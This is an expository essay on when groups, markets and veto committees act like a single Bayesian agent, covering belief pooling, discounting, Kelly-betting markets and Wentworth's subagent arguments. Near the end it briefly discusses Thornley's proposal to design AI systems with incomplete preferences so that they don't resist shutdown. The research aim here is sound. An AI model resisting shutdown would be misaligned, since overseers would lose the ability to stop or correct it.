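The robot prefers to give the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, although neither of them cares about the colour. The impossibility theorems exclude this preference because they require the group to value an outcome equally in every state that its members have beliefs about. The imaginary agent's utility function is also fixed, but it depends on an extra hidden state, namely whose decision problem is the real one. The colour matters to the agent only as evidence about that state.

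The same example shows why dictatorship is the only other way to keep the robot's ranking from depending on the cake's color. If Alice's starting weight is w, the robot ranks divisions by 9wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂ after a red cake and by wU₁ + 9(1 − w)U₂ after a green one. The two formulas give the same ranking of all lotteries over divisions only if w is 0 or 1, which means one person has all the weight.

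Mongin confirms in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the problem disappears if utility may depend freely on the state. But then choices no longer determine the group's probabilities, just as they didn't determine the two holidaymakers'. Mongin also considered Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's stricter theory, which uses stipulated probabilities to recover people's own. The impossibility returns under that theory, but only for some states and with stronger assumptions. It is hard to recover probabilities for the robot's extra state this way, because Alice and Bob can bet on the colour of a cake but not on an imaginary coin.

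### Agreement for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the requirement that a group follow every unanimous preference. They describe two gentlemen who may fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. A duel is therefore worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, so both want to fight. The two men agree only because their opposite beliefs about who will win cancel out their opposite wishes about who should.

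Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity. Each gentleman may have good reasons of his own, and the problem arises because their reasons differ.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow its members only when they agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. They prove that the group meets this requirement exactly when its belief is a weighted sum of the members' beliefs and its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, a win for either gentleman is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 to the group, so it opposes the duel whoever is likely to win. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the gentlemen's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel would be wrong.

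The bet on the cake also depends on contradictory beliefs. The bet produces a total utility of 30 and an even split produces 40, whatever the cake's colour. An outsider who cared equally about Alice and Bob would split the cake without needing an opinion about its colour.

Which standard is better depends on what the group's decision is for. Critch is concerned with parties who could refuse to cooperate, such as two nations that might each build their own machine if a shared one looked less attractive. Such parties may never agree to use an agent that ignores their beliefs. A public authority that acts for people whether or not they agree to it has more reason to consider how they will actually fare, and so to ignore agreement that depends on one of them being wrong.

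### Groups that have to remember who was right

A group that averages its members' beliefs assigns a single probability to every event, but it may not update by Bayes' rule. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows this with another duel. The first man will win if he is stronger, and the second will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon. Both men then learn that the second doesn't have a better weapon.

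| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's belief | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average of their beliefs after the news | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Bayes' rule applied to the earlier average | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

In this version the group values a win for the first man at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2. By Bayes' rule, a duel should now be worth 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.17 × 2, or about 0.08, so a group that planned ahead would allow the duel if this news arrived. But when the men average their updated beliefs, the duel is worth about −0.19, and the group forbids it.

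Critch and Russell's method of shifting weights would correct the group's belief. The first man had given the news a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3, so the weights on their beliefs should move from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25. The first man now puts the probability that he is the stronger at 0.94, and the second puts it at 0.5. The new weighted average is 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.83, as Bayes' rule requires.

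According to Dietrich, no rule for averaging beliefs can achieve this if its weights depend only on the members' present beliefs and values, unless it gives one member all the weight. Present beliefs don't show how well each member predicted the news, so the group has to keep a record of the weights. The weights are then an internal state, as wealth can be in a market. Two groups whose members now match one for one in beliefs and tastes may still choose differently, because different members made the better predictions in the past. Their choices depend on history, and a learning account fits them.

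Dietrich's own solution needs no such record. The group raises each member's probabilities to a power that reflects that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to add up to 1. Learning that an event has happened multiplies all of a member's remaining probabilities by the same number, so the group reaches the same probabilities whether it combines beliefs before or after the news. In the example, the group gives the first man an 80 percent chance after the news, and the duel is worth just over zero.

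Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three states, combining beliefs in this way and utilities by a weighted sum is the only method that meets four requirements. The group must maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, respond smoothly to small changes in its members, and be indifferent whenever members who share all their beliefs are indifferent. Dietrich requires less respect for unanimity than Gilboa and colleagues do. Before the news, Dietrich's group opposes a duel that both men want.

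Dietrich chose the weaker requirement because people may agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. For example, everyone may expect Brexit to harm the economy, some because they think the government's advisers correctly predicted harm, and others because they think the advisers wrongly denied it.

### One person with an unknown hazard

Members of a group may also differ in patience. Jackson and Yariv (2011) point out in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that these differences have much the same structure as differences in beliefs, with dates in place of states and discount factors in place of probabilities.

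Someone may prefer a reward now to a larger one later because the later reward might never arrive. Suppose that promises lapse at a constant rate λ, the hazard, so that a reward due in t years arrives with probability e^(−λt). If she doesn't know λ, and her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, she has to average over all its possible values:

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

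Psychologists call this curve hyperbolic discounting. Peter Sozou derived it from an unknown hazard in 1998.

Suppose k is 0.1. She prefers $100 now to $108 in a year, because the later payment is worth 108/1.1, or about $98. But she prefers $108 in eleven years to $100 in ten, because the first is worth about $51 and the second $50. It looks as though she will change her mind in ten years and take the $100.

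She won't if she is a Bayesian. If the offer is still open after ten years, she has evidence that promises are safer than she feared, and her mean estimate of the hazard falls to k/(1 + 10k) = 0.05. The $108 due in a year is now worth $108/1.05, or about $103, so she waits for it as planned.

Halevy's *Diminishing Impatience* (2005) shows more generally that a Bayesian who doesn't know how long she will live keeps to her plans exactly when the weight she gives a benefit, apart from any risk of losing it, falls by a constant proportion with each unit of delay. She may still look less and less impatient about the distant future, even though the risk of death rises with age, because each year she survives is evidence that she is less frail than she thought. Halevy adds that all the experiments he knew of had tested people's impatience on a single date, so they couldn't show whether anyone would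 reverse a decision.

People seem to reverse some decisions, and an unknown hazard can't explain all of these reversals. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* discusses someone who decides in February to spend seven hours on her tax return on April 1 rather than eight hours on April 15, but puts it off as April 1 approaches. One reason to delay an unpleasant task is that it might disappear. But by the end of March it hasn't, so a Bayesian should think it less likely to disappear than before and be more willing to start.

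Dasgupta and Maskin consider a different kind of uncertainty, about when a reward will arrive. Blackberries are better than raspberries but usually ripen later. A blackbird may wait for them partly because they might ripen early. The chance of an early crop shrinks with each day that they don't, and eventually the bird may do better to switch to the raspberries. This reversal does fit a learning account, because a bird that could plan would have planned from the start to switch if the blackberries hadn't ripened by then.

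### Members who differ in patience

In Jackson and Yariv's example, Constantine and Patience share everything they consume and maximise the sum of their utilities. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. Ten units of utility today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the values are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But if they add up their utilities again the next day, they take the 10. They learned nothing overnight, so they have broken the agreement condition.

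If a group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average discounting is 1/(1 + t). One person with an unknown hazard of mean 1 has the same discount curve, but only the group will abandon its plans. Jackson and Yariv prove that whenever discount factors differ, any method of combining utilities that respects unanimity and has no dictator leads to inconsistent choices.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the proof assumes the group judges the future in the same way on every date. The group can be consistent if the weights it gives its members can change over time. They prove that, for groups that maximise a weighted sum of their members' discounted utilities, the only rule that works is to multiply each member's weight by their discount factor every period. After one day, the couple's weights are in the proportion 0.5 to 0.8, or about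 0.38 and 0.62. Fifteen units the next day are then worth 15 × (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8), or about 10.3, so the couple wait as planned.

These are also the probabilities of a Bayesian who thought a promise's daily chance of lapsing was equally likely to be one half or one fifth, and who has just seen a promise survive a day. But if the promise had lapsed, her probabilities would have moved the other way. The couple always knew that the day would pass, so their weights were certain to move towards Patience, whereas a learner's probabilities can't be certain to move in a particular direction.

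Millner and Heal show, however, that the drift is equivalent to keeping the weights fixed and counting everyone's utility from the original date, so the couple's ranking of benefits on particular dates never changes. It would change only if they reset their weights each morning.

A consistent group therefore has to remember when it began. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows when a group that respects unanimity can ignore its past and still be consistent. The conditions are strict, and the group can apply the same discounting from every starting date only if all its members share one constant discount rate. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) avoids this restriction for prizes that arrive at random dates by averaging the certain dates that members consider as good as the random one, but the group must then give up maximising expected discounted utility.

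*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) shows that the changing weights arise without a special rule when people with different discount factors pool their capital and agree on a Pareto optimal plan for saving and consumption. The weights change because the impatient members take more of their share early.

Whether a group's decisions should depend on its past is partly a question of fairness. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who resets the weights would give some of Bertha's money to Ada. Most people would probably find that unfair. A planner who carries the original weights forward would leave Bertha's savings alone.

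The evidence on real groups is mixed. Jackson and Yariv asked people in a laboratory to choose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of them favoured the present in the way the couple did, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's standard. Millner and Heal object that participants made each choice once and couldn't revise it later, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would abandon a plan. They also cite a study of household spending in which Adams and colleagues rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for weights that change as consistency requires.

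Millner and Heal expect less consistency when a group's members are replaced. If a country finds oil, each generation will decide how much to extract by weighing the opinions of people then alive. The weights reset with each generation, so a later one may overturn an earlier plan even if it has the same mix of patient and impatient citizens and has learned nothing new about the oil.

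## When a market or committee acts as one Bayesian

Alice and Bob's robot chooses like a Bayesian who isn't sure whose interests count and cares who gets each slice of cake. Someone who trades with a market, however, usually sees only its total holdings. A market has a representative agent if a single maximiser who cared only about those totals would make the same trades. This requirement is stricter, and whether a market meets it depends largely on how its members' attitudes to risk change with their wealth.

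### Traders with logarithmic utility

Nora and Omar have $100 each. Nora thinks that the chance of rain on any given day is 0.8, and Omar thinks it is 0.4. Every day they can trade tickets that pay $1 if it rains the next day. Each of them wants to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, a policy that gamblers call Kelly betting. A trader with wealth w who thinks rain has a probability of b, and who can trade at a price of p, then wants to buy

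w(b − p) / (p(1 − p))

tickets. If the number is negative, the trader sells tickets.

At 60 cents, Nora wants to buy 83⅓ tickets and Omar wants to sell 83⅓, so the market clears. If it rains, Nora ends up with $133.33 and Omar with $66.67. Their shares of the total are now 2/3 and 1/3, and the next day's price is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 67 cents. If it stays dry, Nora has $50 and Omar $150, and the next price is 50 cents.

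Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that this pattern is general. The price is always the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and after rain each trader's share changes by the rule

new share = old share × b / p

This is Bayes' rule, with the old share as the prior probability that the trader is right, b as the probability of rain if so, and p as the overall probability of rain. The market therefore behaves like one person who began by thinking that Nora and Omar were equally likely to be right, even though neither trader has changed their mind. By the market's own probabilities, the next price averages 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, as the averaging condition requires.

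The traders still act like one Bayesian when they trade with outsiders who set their own price for the tickets. At any price p, the traders' total demand is W(B − p) / (p(1 − p)), where W is their total wealth and B is their wealth-weighted belief. A single trader with logarithmic utility, wealth W and belief B would demand the same number of tickets. For example, if outsiders offer tickets at 50 cents, Nora buys 120 and Omar sells 40, so together they buy 80. If it then rains, Nora has $160 and Omar has $80, so their shares of the total wealth are again 2/3 and 1/3.

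Beygelzimer and colleagues also show that such a market can't do much worse than its best trader, whatever the weather. A trader's final share is her starting share times the probability she gave to the whole sequence of results, divided by the probability the market gave it. Since no share can exceed 1, the market must have given the sequence at least half the probability that the better of Nora and Omar gave it. With a hundred equally rich traders, the market's probability must be at least a hundredth of the best trader's.

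In one simulation, a hundred traders started with equal wealth, and each held a fixed, random belief between 0 and 1 about the chance of an event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth was concentrated among traders who put its chance near two-thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs almost exactly matched the curve that Bayes' rule gives for someone who began with no idea of the frequency. However, trading can only shift wealth toward beliefs that someone in the market already holds. If it rains on half of all days, Omar will end up with nearly all the money because his forecast of 0.4 is the better of the two, and the price will settle near 40 cents.

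In the general model of *Diverse Beliefs* (2010), each trader can also be a Bayesian who updates probabilities as results come in. The rule for wealth shares stays the same, but b is now the trader's current belief.

Many gamblers bet only a fraction of what the Kelly formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full amount on a mixture of one's own belief and the market price. In a simulation where traders bet a fifth of the full amount, the market price reacted too strongly to recent results. It followed a running frequency in which each result's weight fell by about 4 percent each round. A Bayesian would weight old and new results equally if they thought the chance of the event was fixed, but not if they suspected it was changing.

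### Other attitudes to risk

The economist Robert Wilson studied the general problem in *The theory of syndicates* (1968). A syndicate is a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and shares the proceeds, and Wilson asked when it has a utility function and a probability of its own. The answer depends on its members' risk tolerance, defined for a person who consumes c as

T(c) = −u′(c) / u″(c)

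For logarithmic utility, risk tolerance T(c) equals c, so someone twice as rich will take gambles twice as large. For exponential utility, −e^(−ac), it is 1/a at every level of wealth. For power utility, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), it is c/γ.

Gollier (2006), in *Whom should we believe?*, builds on Wilson's results for groups that share risks efficiently. Members who tolerate more risk carry more of it, and their beliefs have more weight in the group's beliefs. If one member's probability for an event rises by 1 percent of its value, the group acts as if its own probability had risen by 1 percent multiplied by that member's share of the group's total risk tolerance.

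Suppose Nora has logarithmic utility and Omar has power utility with γ = 2. They agree about how likely some event is, and the group gives them equal weight. If they have 2 units to share when the event happens, the efficient division gives each of them 1. Nora's risk tolerance is then 1 and Omar's is ½, so Nora's belief has a weight of 2/3. If they have 6 units to share, Nora gets 4 and Omar gets 2. Their tolerances are then 4 and 1, so Nora's belief has a weight of 4/5. The larger total makes the group rely more on Nora's belief, although it is no evidence that she is the better forecaster. The group has no probability that depends only on the event, so it isn't a Bayesian with one utility function over totals.

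Gollier, restating Wilson, proves that the weights are independent of the group's wealth exactly when every member's risk tolerance has the form a + bc, where b is the same for everyone but a can vary. Logarithmic utilities meet this condition with b = 1, exponential utilities with b = 0, and power utilities if everyone has the same γ. Under this condition, members who have the same beliefs divide the proceeds linearly.

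In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected Wilson on one point. When members' beliefs differ, linear sharing is sufficient for a syndicate to exist, but some groups with particular beliefs can form one without it. Linear sharing is necessary if a group is to remain a syndicate whatever its members come to believe.

### Exponential utility and fixed opinions

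If Nora and Omar had exponential utility instead, the number of tickets each wanted would depend on belief, price and risk tolerance, but not on wealth. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, show that for a single event, the odds implied by the price are a geometric mean of the traders' odds, weighted by risk tolerance. Nora's odds on rain are 4 to 1 and Omar's are 2 to 3. With equal tolerances, the geometric mean is √(4 × 2/3), or about 1.63, so a ticket costs 62 cents. If Nora had twice Omar's tolerance, it would cost 69 cents.

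Pennock and Wellman also prove that the traders' total demand equals that of one "super-agent" who holds this pooled belief and whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs. The super-agent therefore tolerates more risk than any one trader.

In the exponential market, a rainy day makes Nora richer and Omar poorer, but their bets don't change, and the price is 62 cents again. It will still be 62 cents after a year of drought unless one of them learns something. Both the logarithmic and exponential markets act as one Bayesian. The logarithmic market acts like a person who is unsure whether the chance of rain is 0.8 or 0.4 and finds out by watching, while the exponential market acts like a person who was certain before the first day that it is 0.62. If a forecast leads both Nora and Omar to triple their odds on rain, the pooled odds also triple. Dietrich favored geometric pooling because it has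 this property.

### Payments on several dates

Power utilities with a shared γ other than 1 cause trouble when the group consumes on more than one date. Suppose the group gives each history h the weight

m(h) = (k₁P₁(h)^(1/γ) + k₂P₂(h)^(1/γ))^γ

where P₁ and P₂ are the members' probabilities and k₁ and k₂ are their shares of influence, which add up to 1. With γ = 1 this is an ordinary average, and the weights of rain and no rain add up to 1. With γ = 2 and equal influence, Nora's and Omar's beliefs give rain a weight of 0.583 and no rain a weight of 0.373, for a total of 0.956.

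If everything is paid out on one date, the shortfall doesn't affect the group's choices. Zimper (2022), in *Belief aggregation for representative agent models*, removes it by dividing each weight by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39. But if the group also consumes today, the total affects how it compares the two dates. The group then values a sure unit tomorrow 4.4 percent less than a unit today, even if neither member discounts the future. With γ = ½ the total is 1.08, and the group values a sure unit tomorrow more than a unit today.

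The reason is that both members expect to win their bets. People with γ above 1 consume more now because they expect to be richer, whereas people with γ below 1 save more to bet with. The two effects cancel out at γ = 1.

Jouini and Napp (2007), in *Consensus Consumer and Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, derive this correction for markets in general. They find that a group's beliefs can be combined into one if we also give the group an extra discount factor, which in standard cases grows with the spread of its members' beliefs. In the continuous-time model of Hara (2010), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs in a Continuous-Time Model*, the extra discount rate is

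½ × (1 − 1/γ) × variance of the members' beliefs

where members with more consumption count for more in the variance. As winners take a larger part of the total, the variance changes, and so does the group's patience. Hara describes a case in which the extra rate declines along a hyperbola although every member discounts at the same constant rate. A group like this doesn't fit the learning account, because the results of past bets alter how it weighs the present against the future, as well as what it believes.

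### When the distribution of wealth doesn't matter

In 1953 the economist William Gorman described groups whose total demand is the same however their members divide the wealth. At any given prices, one more dollar must have the same effect on purchases whoever receives it. Person i's demand for a good then has the form

aᵢ + b × wealthᵢ

where aᵢ and b may depend on prices, but only aᵢ may differ between people. When we add up the members' demands, only their total wealth appears.

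Suppose Ann spends her first $20 on coffee and Ben spends his first $20 on tea. Each spends half of any further money on bread and half on cheese. If $10 passes from Ann to Ben, she buys $5 less bread and $5 less cheese, and he buys $5 more of each. Their total purchases stay the same, as long as both can still afford their drinks.

Traders with exponential utility satisfy Gorman's condition for bets even when they disagree, because an extra dollar doesn't change how much any of them bets. Traders with logarithmic utility satisfy it only if they share beliefs. Nora and Omar disagree, so at a price of 60 cents, Nora puts half of any extra dollar into bets on rain, and Omar puts a third of it into bets against. The distribution of wealth therefore affects their market's choices. The market still acts as one Bayesian because, as long as its members gain and lose money only by betting, each member's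 share of the wealth changes as a probability does under Bayes' rule.

### Wealth that moves without news

Suppose Nora and Omar again have logarithmic utility and $100 each, and also own identical paintings that neither of them values. A collector buys one for $100. If the collector happens to buy Nora's, she has $200 of the $300 in the market, and the price of a rain ticket rises from 60 to 67 cents, as it would after a rainy day. If the collector buys Omar's, the price falls to 53 cents.

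In both cases the market has sold one painting for $100 and has $300 and one painting left. But if an outsider offers to trade rain tickets at 60 cents, the market will buy some in the first case and sell some in the second. A maximiser who cared only about totals, and who knew that the collector's choice had nothing to do with the weather, would do the same in both cases. This market therefore has no representative agent. Its distribution of wealth is an internal state, which has changed without anyone learning anything about rain.

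An observer who saw only the prices could easily miss this. If the collector was equally likely to buy either painting, the price after the sale averages 60 cents, so the averaging condition holds. Comparing the prices with the weather would reveal the problem, because rain would be no more common after the price had risen to 67 cents than after it had fallen to 53.

Nora and Omar could have solved the problem with insurance, by agreeing before the collector arrived to split the proceeds. Each would then have $150 after the sale, and a ticket would still cost 60 cents. If they had disagreed about whose painting would sell, they could have bet on it, and any shift of wealth would have followed Bayes' rule. So the problem comes from changes in wealth that the members couldn't trade on in advance. Real markets offer no way to trade on many of these changes, including most changes in what people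 can earn.

Economists sometimes use "representative agent" in a weaker sense, for an agent who only has to fit one set of equilibrium prices. Zimper shows that if members can bet on every possible state, there are always beliefs that would make a single agent content to hold what the market holds at those prices. We can always find such an agent, much as we can always find a signal to explain one change of mind, but she may not fit when prices change. With logarithmic utility, each member's influence equals their share of wealth at any prices. With other power utilities, influence also depends on the prices at which members trade, so a group that disagrees can act as one agent only if it fixes each member's influence beforehand.

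### Committees with vetoes

Wentworth's first answer, in *Why Subagents?*, was to model such systems as committees in which every member has a veto. His pizza-eater, which keeps whichever topping it has, could be a committee of two, with one member who cares only about having pepperoni and another who cares only about having mushrooms. Both members accept adding either topping to a plain cheese pizza, or adding the second topping to a pizza that has one. But the member who would lose its topping vetoes any swap.

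A committee of this kind can represent any consistent set of preferences over finitely many options. It has one member for each complete ranking that respects all the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers B to A, every member ranks B higher, so nobody vetoes a move from A to B. If the agent doesn't prefer B to A, at least one member ranks A higher and vetoes the move.

A smaller committee is usually enough. Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings that reproduces the preferences their order dimension. It is two for the pizza-eater, because a single ranking would have to put one topping above the other. An agent that never gives up a topping it has needs three members for three toppings and ten members for ten.

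Such a committee isn't a learner. Suppose it has a cheese pizza and someone offers it pepperoni or mushroom instead. Its preferences don't determine which pizza it takes, but it will certainly keep whichever it takes. It therefore chooses its later preference by choosing a pizza, as the traveller does by choosing a route.

A market works similarly, because traders accept only deals that don't leave them worse off. Nora and Omar's market will never move between the distribution of wealth in which Nora has $200 and the one in which Omar does, because one of them would always refuse. When an outsider proposes a trade, the members may be able to carry it out in several ways, and Wentworth's committee accepts if at least one of those ways leaves no member worse off.

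### Contracts that complete a ranking

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that members of a veto committee will usually want to give up some of their vetoes. They credit the central idea to a colleague, Nate Soares, who had argued that a market of maximisers would become a single maximiser once its members could sign contracts.

In their example they share a pizza, and both must approve any change of topping. Their utilities are as follows.

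| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can't rank anchovy against either.

Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer to switch, which is equally likely to be for anchovy or pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. David's expected utility is 2.25 and John's is 1.75. Now suppose they sign a contract beforehand. John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They then end up with anchovy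 half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

This simple exchange doesn't always suit both of them. If three-quarters of the offers are pepperoni, David will have to give up anchovy more often than John has to accept it, and his expected utility will fall from 2.375 to 2.25. They can solve this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David loses his veto with a probability of only one-third. Anchovy then turns up half the time, as it would without a contract, and pepperoni replaces every mushroom pizza. Each gains 0.125 in expected utility.

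Wentworth and Lorell find that such a gain is possible whenever the group prefers B to A but can't rank some third option C against either. They call these preferences strongly incomplete. They show that if no three options fit this pattern, we can treat every missing preference as a tie and describe the group by an ordinary utility function.

By this definition, the pizza-eater of 2019 may have been a maximiser all along. It could have assigned cheese a utility of 0, either topping alone 1 and both toppings 2, and kept what it had when two options tied. To test whether it can't compare the toppings, we could offer it mushroom plus a dollar in exchange for its pepperoni. If it refuses that trade, and also refuses to trade mushroom alone for pepperoni, then it can't rank pepperoni against mushroom, with or without the dollar, so its preferences are strongly incomplete.

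If a market has no representative agent because its members lack the right contracts, someone could charge a fee for arranging those contracts. So Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that markets have representative agents, "why ain't you rich yet?" One reply is that many of these contracts are impossible to enforce. Nora can't easily insure Omar's future earnings if he can choose to work less once he has the policy.

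The proof also makes the simplifying assumption that members accept or refuse each pizza on its own, even though they sign the contract for the sake of later ones. A member who looked ahead might want a mushroom pizza to trade to a vegetarian for sausage, and would want it less as time ran out or after hearing that few vegetarians were coming. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that members commit to a policy that can respond to news, rather than to one fixed ranking.

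### When the members expect different offers

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both members agree about which offers are likely. Suppose instead that David expects three-quarters of offers to be pepperoni, while John expects three-quarters to be anchovy. Each then expects to use his own veto more often than the other will. David will sign only if John is at least one and a half times as likely to lose his veto as David is. John requires the reverse, so no lottery over vetoes can satisfy both.

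A side bet can make both members willing to give up their vetoes. Suppose John and David each expect to lose 0.125 by giving up their vetoes outright. They also agree that John will pay David an amount worth 0.5 if the offer is pepperoni, and that David will pay John the same if it is anchovy. Each expects to gain 0.25 from the bet, which is more than he expects to lose, so both accept the deal. Wentworth and Lorell mention bets and insurance as a possible repair but don't work out an example. If the members use every bet that both would welcome, the group reaches a Pareto optimal policy, which Critch and Russell's shifting weights describe.

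### Can a group decline to complete its ranking?

Wentworth and Lorell wrote in response to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences without harming itself if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The usual worry is that an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between either and anchovy, will swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, and so end up worse off. An agent that follows Thornley's rule will refuse mushroom if it once gave up pepperoni and may accept it otherwise. Its choices depend on its history even though it has learned nothing and its tastes haven't changed.

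That rule prevents a loss, but it doesn't secure the gain from a contract. Sami Petersen's reply describes an agent that does both. The agent compares whole plans at the start, discards any plan that is worse than another by its own incomplete preferences, and carries out one of the rest. In the example with equally likely offers, keeping both vetoes is worse for David and for John than giving them up, so a committee that chose this way would discard the plan to keep them.

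Several plans would remain, however. If John alone gives up his veto, David expects 2.75 and John 1.5, compared with 2.5 and 2 if both give up their vetoes. The committee can't rank these two plans, but it can carry out one without ranking them.

Wentworth objected that such examples contain very few possible trades, and that in a larger world an agent would meet enough trades to make its preferences complete in practice. Petersen answered that the results hold for decision problems of any size. The results also limit how much earlier choices can constrain the agent when it meets offers it hadn't foreseen.

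As long as a group is carrying out an undominated plan, an outside observer will see choices that match those of some single maximiser. If an offer arrives that the plan doesn't cover, a group whose preferences are still incomplete may choose either way, whereas a maximiser with a strict preference must choose the option it prefers.

### Wentworth's conjecture

In 2019 Wentworth conjectured that any path-dependent system that faces uncertainty and can't be exploited behaves like a committee of Bayesian maximisers. He called it "a wide-open problem".

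Existing results cover parts of the conjecture. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if an agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, except the one requiring it to rank every pair of lotteries, it has a set of utility functions that each hold a veto, so it prefers one lottery to another exactly when all of them rank it higher. This is Wentworth's committee for the case where probabilities are known, but its members have no beliefs of their own and nothing to learn. Critch and Russell's theorem does include different beliefs and learning, but it starts from a committee and shows how it should behave. Proving the conjecture would require deriving the committee from an agent's behaviour.

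Even if the conjecture is true and every such system is a committee of Bayesians, the 2023 argument implies that its members may have reason to merge into one agent. Wentworth and Lorell left the cases of differing beliefs and changing information for later work.

He also made a narrower guess, that a neat criterion separates markets that act as one Bayesian from those that don't, and this has held up fairly well. Linear risk tolerance with the same slope for every member is close to that criterion, provided members can insure against anything else that might change their wealth.

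### Sufficient conditions

A group's choices about its totals match those of a single Bayesian maximiser if the conditions in any one row of this table hold. Every row also assumes that members are risk-averse, discount the future at the same rate and can trade freely with one another.

| Members | What else must hold | The single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, different beliefs | Wealth changes only through bets at prices open to all, or members have insured against other changes | Is unsure which member is right, with wealth shares as probabilities |
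| Exponential utility, different beliefs | All payoffs come on one date | Holds a geometric average of the members' beliefs, whatever happens to their wealth |
| Power utility with the same γ, different beliefs | All payoffs come on one date, and members fix their influence in advance | Holds a pooled belief and updates it by Bayes' rule |
| Linear risk tolerance with a common slope, same beliefs | Everyone can afford their minimum needs | Holds the shared belief, whatever the distribution of wealth |
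| Any utilities, same beliefs | Members insure one another fully and keep to the weights they agreed at the start | Maximises a fixed weighted sum of the members' utilities |
| A committee with vetoes, same beliefs | Before any offers arrive, members sign a binding contract that covers them all and that no other contract would improve for everyone | Maximises a fixed weighted sum of the members' utilities |
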